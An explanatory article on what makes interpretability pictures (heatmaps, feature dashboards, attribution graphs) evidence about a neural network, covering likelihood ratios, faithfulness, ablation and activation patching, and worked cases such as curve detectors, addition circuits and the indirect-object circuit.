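# When an interpretability visualization counts as evidence about a model

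## What heatmaps, feature dashboards and attribution graphs show

An interpretability visualization is a picture that researchers make to explain a neural network. It may address a question about a single output, such as which part of an X-ray led the network to report a fracture, or a more general one, such as what a component inside the network responds to. Neural networks learn from data rather than following steps written by hand, so even the people who train one usually cannot say how it reaches an answer.

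Three kinds of picture are common. A heatmap colours each part of an input by how much it mattered for the output. A feature dashboard is a page about one internal component, with examples of the text that activates it. An attribution graph draws a computation as nodes and arrows. Neuronpedia, a public website, hosts dashboards and graphs and lets visitors search more than 50 million components. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried out attribution graphs in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. All three can look convincing and still misrepresent the model, and researchers disagree about what would make one evidence.

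### Activations, features and the networks that extract them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer transforms these lists in turn, and the last layer yields a probability for each possible next token. The numbers in between are the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, which is also hard to decode.

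*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that reading activations one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, roughly a fixed pattern across many neurons, that they take to stand for something, such as a topic or a word.

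A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. It rewrites a list of activations x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, zero in nearly every case. Training rewards the SAE for a close reconstruction and penalises it for using many features at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. The fit was loose. The SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which may leave as much as a third outside the dictionary, and about 65% of the features in the largest one never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

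A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it describes a step from one point in a model to the next, rather than what is present at a single point. It learns to predict the output of part of a layer from that part's input. This part is usually the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token's numbers separately. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains the advantage with an example. Suppose an experiment on one text shows that an early feature for Polish surnames causes a later feature to activate. Researchers may then want to know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature is inactive in some texts where the Polish one is active. With SAEs on either side of the MLP, they can answer only for one input at a time, because the neurons in between behave differently on each.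 A transcoder replaces those neurons with features, so part of the connection between an early feature and a later one is the same for every input. Transcoder features were also no harder to interpret. When the researchers rated 50 features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

### How researchers make each picture

Take a photograph that a classifier labels "dog". The simplest heatmap comes from the gradient, which measures how much the dog score would change if a pixel changed by a tiny amount. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, set out the recipe, one computes

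w = ∂f(x)/∂x at the given image,

where f is the score for the class, keeps the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels, and paints the result. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, works from the activations of a late layer of the network and uses gradients to decide how much weight each set of activations gets. Heatmaps over text colour words instead of pixels, and sometimes take their numbers from attention, the mechanism by which a language model moves information between tokens.

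There are no known correct scores to check a heatmap against. An image has thousands of pixels and the model gives one prediction, so there are infinitely many ways to divide the credit. Researchers narrow the choice with axioms. One requires the scores to add up to the prediction, and another requires a score of zero for any input the model does not depend on. Wang and colleagues warn that a method can satisfy such axioms and still yield nothing meaningful. The obvious check is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the prediction falls, but an image with a hole in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, and that difference may cause the fall.

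Neuronpedia has a dashboard for feature 20156, one of 131,072 features in a dictionary extracted from layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. At the top are two labels written by language models, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code" and "dashboard". Next is a list of promoted tokens, which the feature makes more likely as output. These are spellings of "dashboard" with scores around 2, then "DASH" and "Dash" with scores nearer 1. The suppressed tokens are a jumble that includes "wine", "bite" and "EconPapers", and none scores below −0.36. The page also shows that the feature is active on 0.003% of tokens. Only the first label restricts the feature to code, and it isn't possible to tell from the promoted tokens which label is right.

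The top examples are usually the most persuasive part of a feature dashboard. Templeton and colleagues show passages from the 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly, with each token shaded from white to orange. For their best-known feature, every passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. These passages come from the upper end of the feature's activation range. When the feature is only weakly active, the text may be about other bridges, monuments or tourist attractions.

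Attribution graphs take the most work. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave an 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it answered "DAG". The simplified graph has the prompt at the bottom and the answer at the top. A path rises from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote the right initial in the right position, and the three paths meet in a box labelled "say DAG".

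To build an attribution graph, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features can each write to all later layers. They then built a replacement model by substituting these features for the original model's MLPs. On a varied set of prompts, the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original half the time. So for the prompt under study, they added the remaining error back in and froze the attention patterns at their values from the original run, which made the outputs match exactly. Each arrow in the graph is an estimate of one feature's direct effect on another, computed in this corrected replacement.

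The full graph is too big to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher then labels the features and groups related ones into boxes called supernodes. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, put this manual step at one to two hours per graph and showed that a language model can do the grouping on small graphs for about five cents.

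Some of this machinery affects the finished graph in ways a reader cannot see. The word "National" has almost no influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts by changing where the model attends. The graph would not show this effect because it is computed with attention frozen. They also point out that although the corrected replacement's outputs exactly match the model's, its mechanisms may not. They compare the replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away.

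### Association, intervention and counterfactual

People draw different kinds of claims from these visualizations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association claim is that a feature is active when some X appears. An intervention claim is that changing the feature changes the output. A counterfactual claim is that, on one particular input, the output would have been different without the feature.

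Their worked example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. Suppose the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activations and the refusal rate changes, they have shown that the intervention affects refusal on the prompts they tested, but not that this is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold against new tricks for getting around refusals. A counterfactual claim would be that a specific change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that did get a harmful answer.

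Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But a researcher can run a network twice on the same prompt, once with a feature set to zero, whereas a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it on the same morning. Comparing the two runs shows what that edit does on that prompt. The comparison alone does not, however, show whether the edit removed the concept on the feature's label, and only that concept.

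Templeton and colleagues distinguish association from intervention in their account of a "code error" feature. The feature activates on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. They state that these observations support only a claim about when the feature is active, and they test its effects in separate experiments. Fixing the feature at a high value on correct code made the model produce a false error message, and fixing it at a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

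The top examples on a feature dashboard are evidence of association, even if the feature's label sounds causal. A gradient heatmap measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to the input, but a viewer is likely to assume that the answer would have been different without the bright region. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so viewers may read its arrows as counterfactual claims about that prompt, but the arrows represent effects in the replacement model.

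### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

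Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions that come with sensible-looking heatmaps, and their decisions improve, even though none of the heatmaps shows how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings of an explanation nor the success of its users can measure faithfulness. People cannot judge by eye whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

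They doubt that a perfectly faithful explanation will ever exist, because explanations lose information when they simplify, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe the model's reasoning directly, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and the conclusions vary across tasks and models.

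### Evidence as a ratio

A picture supports a claim to the extent that the picture is likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the general rule. For evidence E and two incompatible hypotheses H₁ and H₂, the ratio

P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

measures how strongly E favours H₁ over H₂. The size of either probability on its own is irrelevant. (Not every school of statistics accepts this. The classical school of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson rejects it.)

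How much a clean picture should raise belief in a mechanism depends heavily on how often the method produces one when the mechanism is absent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a model contains a certain mechanism, such as one that works out "Texas" on the way from Dallas to Austin, and the visualization method gives a clean picture 90% of the time when the mechanism exists. Out of 100 such models, 30 have the mechanism, and 27 of those yield a clean picture. If the method also gives a clean picture in 80% of the 70 models without the mechanism, it produces 56 false ones, so 27 of 83 clean pictures are genuine and belief should rise from 0.3 to about 0.33. If that rate is only 10%, the method produces 7 false ones, so 27 of 34 are genuine and belief should rise to about 0.79. The likelihood ratio is 1.125 (0.9/0.8) in the first case and 9 (0.9/0.1) in the second, though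 the picture could look the same in both.

Researchers therefore have to measure how often a method produces clean pictures of mechanisms that are absent, because they can't learn this rate by studying the picture more closely. The rate can differ between a network with random weights, a trained network that has memorised the answer, and a trained network that reaches it by another route. Some statisticians refuse to assign a definite likelihood to a hypothesis like "the mechanism is absent", which covers all three cases. In practice, a picture can be strong evidence against random weights but very weak evidence against a rival mechanism.

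Patel and colleagues generated graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia, had a language model rate how interesting they were, reviewed ten by hand and presented two. In one of the two, features related to rivers are active before the model completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". They offer this as a proof of concept for exploration and treat attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses. Because the river graph was selected from 1,000, using it as evidence of planning would require knowing how convincing the best two of 1,000 graphs look when no planning takes place.

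The likelihood ratio depends on the claim, so one picture can have several. A dashboard whose top examples all mention the Golden Gate Bridge is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge, because those examples would be very unlikely if it didn't. The examples alone have a ratio not far from 1 for the claim that the feature influences what the model writes, because the same examples could appear even if the model made no use of the feature.

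### The people who make and judge the pictures

Several research communities use these visualizations, and they have different standards of evidence. Heatmaps come largely from computer vision and explainable AI, where researchers usually asked why a model made a particular decision. Researchers in language processing had been analysing neural models since about 2016, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which traces the field's history, shows that they met many of today's problems early. They argued over whether attention maps explain anything. They also found that probes, small classifiers that read a property out of a model's activations, could seem to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits inside a network from heatmaps, which had come under suspicion.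 That work moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and, in 2021, from images to language. It drew in newcomers worried about the risks of AI, who until mid-2023 published mostly on blogs and forums, and language-processing researchers complained publicly that they were reinventing old methods. Specialists in causal inference, such as Joshi and colleagues, ask what quantity an experiment estimates and which rival explanations it does not rule out. Researchers in human-computer interaction test what people do with an explanation.

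Saphra and Wiegreffe count four current meanings of the word "mechanistic". The strict meaning is research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one is any research on a network's internals. The word can also refer to the work of the community around Olah's programme, or to the whole field of interpretability. In a popular guide, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in that community, counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper he credited with the technique. A reader who sees the word in a caption therefore cannot assume that anyone has tested a cause. The communities also lack a shared standard for such tests. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for one and suggests that every claim should specify its nodes, edges, interventions and numerical results.

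Researchers hold four views of what makes a picture evidence. The first is that detailed structure is itself evidence, because many specific parts are unlikely to fit together by chance. The second is that a picture is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the model and finds the effect the picture predicts. The third is that a picture counts only if it beats a null model, a comparison case known to lack the mechanism, and if its makers state the assumptions their claim needs. Researchers who hold the fourth view judge a picture by what it lets people do, such as predict a model's behaviour or find a fault in it.

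## The view that detailed structure in a picture is itself evidence

The case for careful looking comes mainly from the Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in 2020 in the online journal Distill, and from Anthropic's interpretability team. These researchers often compare it to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* contained the first picture of a cell, and *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that this discovery changed the world even though it was qualitative. They want to study a neural network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims about small parts of it that an experiment could refute.

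In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a note from March 2024, Olah and Jermyn ask how anyone can tell that a qualitative result is real without a tool like statistical significance. They rely on what they call the signal of structure, a pattern in the observations that cannot be an artifact of the measurement or have come from another source, so it must reflect something in the object under study, even if nobody understands what. Unlike a significance test, which checks a prediction made in advance, this method needs no prediction. The researcher comes across a pattern so intricate that chance is no longer a serious explanation.

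In the likelihood ratio, P(E | noise) is so small that nobody needs to measure it. A lens flare can distort an image, but it can't produce a pattern of cells. Olah and Jermyn apply the same reasoning to DeepDream pictures, which researchers make by altering an image until a network's neurons respond strongly, and to the weights between curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They add that cherry-picking doesn't invalidate such findings, since the cells would be real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens without reporting them.

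Detailed structure is evidence against noise, but noise is only one rival explanation. Olah and Jermyn make an exception for certain heatmaps that look highly structured, because most of that structure comes from the original photograph. When a network processes an input, they advise checking both as possible sources of structure before attributing it to the network. Feature dashboards raise the same doubt because text has its own structure. Researchers have examined this possibility by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

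### Seven arguments for curve detectors

An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each tuned to its own angle. In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether such neurons detect what they seem to detect, and many believed that image networks rely almost entirely on texture. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

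Four of the arguments concern what activates the neurons. When the researchers adjusted an image step by step to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, they got curves. This is causal evidence, since everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. The photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain poorer ones. Artificial drawings of curves also activate the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners activate them much less. And when the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation gradually fell as the next neuron in the family became active.

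The remaining arguments come from the weights. A neuron's incoming weights form a curve-shaped band of positive values, so in effect it detects a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. Earlier detectors that face the opposite way inhibit it. The neurons that use its output respond to circles, spirals and other shapes made of curves. Finally, the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it behaved much like the original (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021, *Curve Circuits*).

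These arguments are stronger together because they would fail in different circumstances. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the neurons show clocks, so someone who saw only the top examples might call it a clock detector. The drawings also activate it, though they contain no clocks. One of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's response. Many images in the "unrelated" pile activated the neuron, and when the researchers looked more closely, they found faint curves in many of them. Correcting the labels is plausible, but it favoured the hypothesis, and the researchers did it after seeing the activations.

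Olah and colleagues concede that they have not ruled out a rare second stimulus. The evidence is still strong, but a good part of it comes from experiments rather than from looking at pictures. They drew test images, rotated photographs and rebuilt the circuit, and any of these could have produced results that contradicted the hypothesis.

### The sum 36 + 59

Curves are convenient to study because anyone can draw a new one, but small sums are even more convenient because a researcher can list them all. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and built an attribution graph for the answer, 95. For each feature active at the equals sign, they also made an operand plot, a square grid that shows the feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, with one number along each side. A feature that depends on the total appears as a diagonal line,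 since the total is constant along a diagonal, while one that depends on final digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), describes two paths through the graph. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path handles the final digits exactly. A feature that the researchers label "_6 + _9" is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

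An operand plot has the advantage of covering the whole domain. Suppose every example on a dashboard comes just before a 5. The feature might respond to any sum that ends in 5, or only to sums of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Of the 10,000 sums, 1,000 end in 5, but only 200 combine a 6 with a 9. The two hypotheses agree on those 200 and differ on the other 800, such as 27 + 38, where a "_6 + _9" feature should be inactive. In ordinary text it may be hard to see which numbers produced the 5, and top examples never show where a feature stays inactive.

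Ameisen and colleagues made this mistake. Working from dataset examples alone, they mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature because of what followed it in the text. They also confused approximate features of different scales, and they struggled to tell whether a feature responded to only a few inputs or the dataset contained many of those inputs. They wonder how much worse the errors must be for dozens of gradations of refusal, where nobody can list the whole domain. Outside arithmetic, they label features largely from dataset examples.

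To test the two paths, the researchers reversed the sign of one group of features at a time and measured the effect on the others. Reversing the final-digit features for either number suppressed the whole final-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. Reversing the approximate features did the opposite. With the "_6" features suppressed, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, and the final digit was what 9 + 9 would give, as though the model had used the remaining digit twice. By the same logic, suppressing "_9" should give 92, from 6 + 6, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt".

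Both results support the separation of the paths, since the tens digit was preserved each time. Only one of them fits the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit. If the researchers had printed only the 98, readers would have overestimated how well anyone understands the mechanism.

Some of the structure in the graph also follows from the mathematics of the features. A CLT feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If the two numbers contribute separately, the total has the form g(a, b) = u(a) + v(b), and then

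g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4),

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 as well, so no feature can pick out the sums equal to 5 in one step. Something has to come in between, and features like "_6 + _9" fill that place. Ameisen and colleagues attribute them to the architecture that the model and the CLT share. A graph of correct addition was therefore likely to contain some intermediate step, and finding one is weak evidence about this model in particular. The pairing of exact final digits with rough magnitudes is more informative. Ameisen and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar heuristics by studying individual neurons.

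### Flexible labels and selected graphs

Most attribution graphs have no equivalent of the operand plot. Ameisen and colleagues group features by hand, and the basis for grouping varies with the claim they want to make. Features may go together because they are active in similar contexts, promote similar outputs or have similar arrows. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered every case.

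In the acronym graph, the researchers put three features for the word "Digital" in one box because only its initial D mattered there. That grouping seems harmless, but in a graph for the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" box includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. They do not measure how coherent the boxes are and leave readers to judge whether the groupings are sensible.

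A short label can also make a feature seem more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues came up with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none.

Lindsey and colleagues also chose which graphs to publish. They estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so ten good graphs would come from about forty attempts. The published cases are successes, which they call a biased sample.

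The thirty failures matter little for a claim about a single prompt if the test on that prompt is sound, and Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs. But the failures matter a great deal if the claim is about what the model usually does. In rhyming couplets written by the model, the researchers found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the poems. They can't tell whether the model didn't plan in the other half or their CLT failed to capture the features.

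Cherry-picking was harmless in Hooke's case because he could not have found cells in noise, however long he searched. But a researcher making an attribution graph chooses the prompt, what to leave out, which features to group and what to call them, and each choice can make a coherent picture more likely whether or not the mechanism exists. Lindsey and colleagues guard against part of this by fixing labels and groupings before they measure the effects of interventions, so they cannot change them to suit the results, though they can still choose a label to suit the graph. Ameisen and colleagues also tested arrows in bulk, which reduces the dependence on chosen cases.

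### What looking finds that a metric would miss

Olah and Jermyn agree that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research, but they reply that people can fool themselves with numbers too. For example, the four data sets in Anscombe's quartet share a mean, a standard deviation and a correlation but look nothing alike when plotted. Anthropic had a similar experience when it changed how it trained sparse autoencoders. Summary statistics made the change look promising, and the researchers did not realize that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features.

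Their deeper argument is that a single number can help decide between a few explanations someone has already thought of, but doesn't supply new ones. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible sources of the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and no measurement designed to choose among the listed sources would have revealed it. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at this stage, since even the idea of a feature is still in dispute.

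Lindsey and colleagues found a good example while reading texts that activate the "_6 + _9" feature. Many were not arithmetic problems. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature was active before the year, 1995. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out 36 years after 1959, and 59 + 36 is 95. The model seemed to be computing the date with the same mechanism it uses for plain sums. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "_9 + _9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Researchers would be unlikely to design a benchmark that could have found this. But the list of examples only suggested the idea, and the replacement experiment was needed to show that the feature affected the answer.

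### Tests in the 2026 papers

Two 2026 papers in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's successor to the Distill series, combine pictures with more systematic tests. One of them, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues), presents an interactive tool for studying attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Earlier work had identified one head in Claude 3.5 Haiku as a counter of line width. By browsing ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that it also links the pieces of long words and the two parts into which the model splits a year, such as "1" and "776". The pictures fit a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the pictures.

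Another head seemed to pick out places that do not belong with the rest. The researchers generated 185 sentences that describe five cities as all being in one country, when one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other. If its attention were unrelated to geography, that would happen about 20% of the time. The pattern was much less clean in ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues believe they have isolated only part of what the head does. For a different head, which helps the model answer multiple-choice questions, they have a best guess about what it does but no description precise enough to test.

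*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses more elaborate controls. Its lens turns activations into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the list just before the model gave that answer. Readers could easily take such lists for the model's thoughts.

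To test whether the directions behind these words have a special role, the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using each part in turn, at equal strength. The new concept reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials with the lens part and 5% with the remainder. Without this comparison, a reader could suppose that any direction related to the concept would have worked. The gap is less surprising than it looks, though, because the researchers built the lens from effects on output words, which they acknowledge made some link to the model's reports likely from the start.

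Some results in the thread get less testing than this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments a colleague describes for a few minutes at a lab meeting.

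## The view that a picture is a hypothesis until the model is intervened on

People who hold this view treat a picture of a mechanism as a prediction that certain changes inside the model will have certain effects. They count it as evidence once someone makes those changes and finds the predicted effects.

Two groups have done most to develop this standard. Circuit researchers look for a circuit, a small subset of a model's parts that accounts for most of its performance on a task. Causal-abstraction researchers around Atticus Geiger ask what it takes for a network to carry out a given algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes from philosophy of science the idea that explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it and being able to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise. This standard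 is much easier to apply to neural networks than to brains, because researchers can record and alter any activation in a network.

Some experimental evidence supports their distrust of pictures. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, cite a study by Huang and colleagues of descriptions that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. In that study, some activations correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on the model's predictions in tasks that used that concept.

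### Removing a part or swapping its value

The simplest intervention is ablation. A researcher sets a component's activation to zero, runs the model and checks whether it still does the task. If the model fails, the component was necessary, at least under those conditions. But zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may depend on a component's usual level of activation even when the component has nothing to do with the task, so zeroing it can make the model fail for unrelated reasons. Many researchers therefore substitute the component's average over a set of prompts, which removes only the information that varies between those prompts.

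Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the technique is also known as causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention. In an example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores one component's activation, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with the stored activation in place. If the model now answers "Paris", the stored activation was sufficient to change the answer. The model may still not need that component, since others may carry the same information.

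Both techniques can test a whole circuit. In the table, a clean prompt is one the model answers correctly, and a corrupted prompt is a similar one that lacks the crucial information.

| Prompt | Intervention | Result that supports the circuit | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The model fails | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean values | The model recovers | Sufficiency |
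| Clean | Ablate everything else | The model still succeeds | Sufficiency |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The model still fails | Necessity |

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) set out these four tests in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and point out that one of the two tests of sufficiency is stricter than the other. When researchers restore a circuit in a corrupted run, the restored signal can still pass through parts of the model outside the circuit. Ablating everything outside the circuit prevents this. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, uses the stricter test, setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero.

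The causal-abstraction school uses patching to test a complete algorithm. Consider a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. There are two pairs of shapes, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for it is

B₁ = same(A₁, A₂), B₂ = same(A₃, A₄), C = same(B₁, B₂).

If the first pair matches and the second does not, the algorithm answers no. Replacing B₂ with its value from another puzzle, in which the second pair does match, makes both B₁ and B₂ indicate a match, so the algorithm answers yes. If some part of a network plays the role of B₂, copying its activation from that other puzzle into the first should also make the network answer yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

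Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. In words, changing the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm. In a network trained on the shapes puzzle, researchers could not find sets of neurons that met the condition. They did find a match after rotating the axes along which they described a layer's activations. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, present patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in this common language.

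### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. They measured its preference by the logit difference, its raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

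Their diagram contains 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Others use this information to direct the attention of a final group, the name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. To test the diagram, the researchers replaced every head outside it with its average over sentences containing three unrelated names, such as one in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys the flowers. These averages preserve the grammar but not the repetition of a name.

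Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. This is narrower than the general idea of matching what a model computes, because it compares only average performance.
- Completeness requires |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit. The circuit and the model should suffer equally when both lose the same heads.
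- Minimality requires every head v to matter in some setting. There must be a set K for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The completeness test detects redundant components that a diagram leaves out. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough for the task, a diagram of one passes the faithfulness test. Removing that circuit from both the diagram and the model leaves the diagram empty, but the model still works.

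The full circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler version without two of the classes had a gap of only 0.1, yet it did much worse on the completeness test that removes heads at random. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a diagram includes everything that matters. The full circuit passed the completeness tests with random sets and whole classes, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps as large as 3.09, close to the model's entire logit difference. Every head met the minimality criterion, though some contributed only about 1% of that difference.

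### Backup parts

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in this circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they call backup name movers, took over the copying. Someone who ran only that test might have wrongly concluded that the name movers hardly mattered. The researchers suspect that the model developed these backups because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training.

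Redundancy affects the two kinds of intervention differently. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that the effect of patching a part in and the effect of removing it depend on different quantities, neither of which limits the other without further assumptions. If each of three parts can produce the answer by itself, patching any one of them changes the answer, but ablating any one changes nothing. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) endorses Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test in both directions. A part that is sufficient but looks unnecessary may well have a backup, which researchers can look for by ablating parts in combination, but they cannot try every combination because the number doubles with each added part.

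### The subspace illusion

Patching a whole component is crude because one component may carry several kinds of information. Researchers often patch along a single direction instead, which they may find with distributed alignment search. This method adjusts a direction until patching along it has the intended effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that a patch can have that effect even when the model doesn't normally use the direction.

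Their example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

x → h = (x, 0, x) → y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero in normal use.

Now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the first two units. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). Their projections on v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds

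(4/√2)·v = (2, 2, 0)

and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. Patching the third unit, the true carrier, also gives 5, whereas patching the first or second unit alone leaves the output at 1. Along v, the disconnected unit supplies the difference between the inputs and the dormant unit turns it into an effect.

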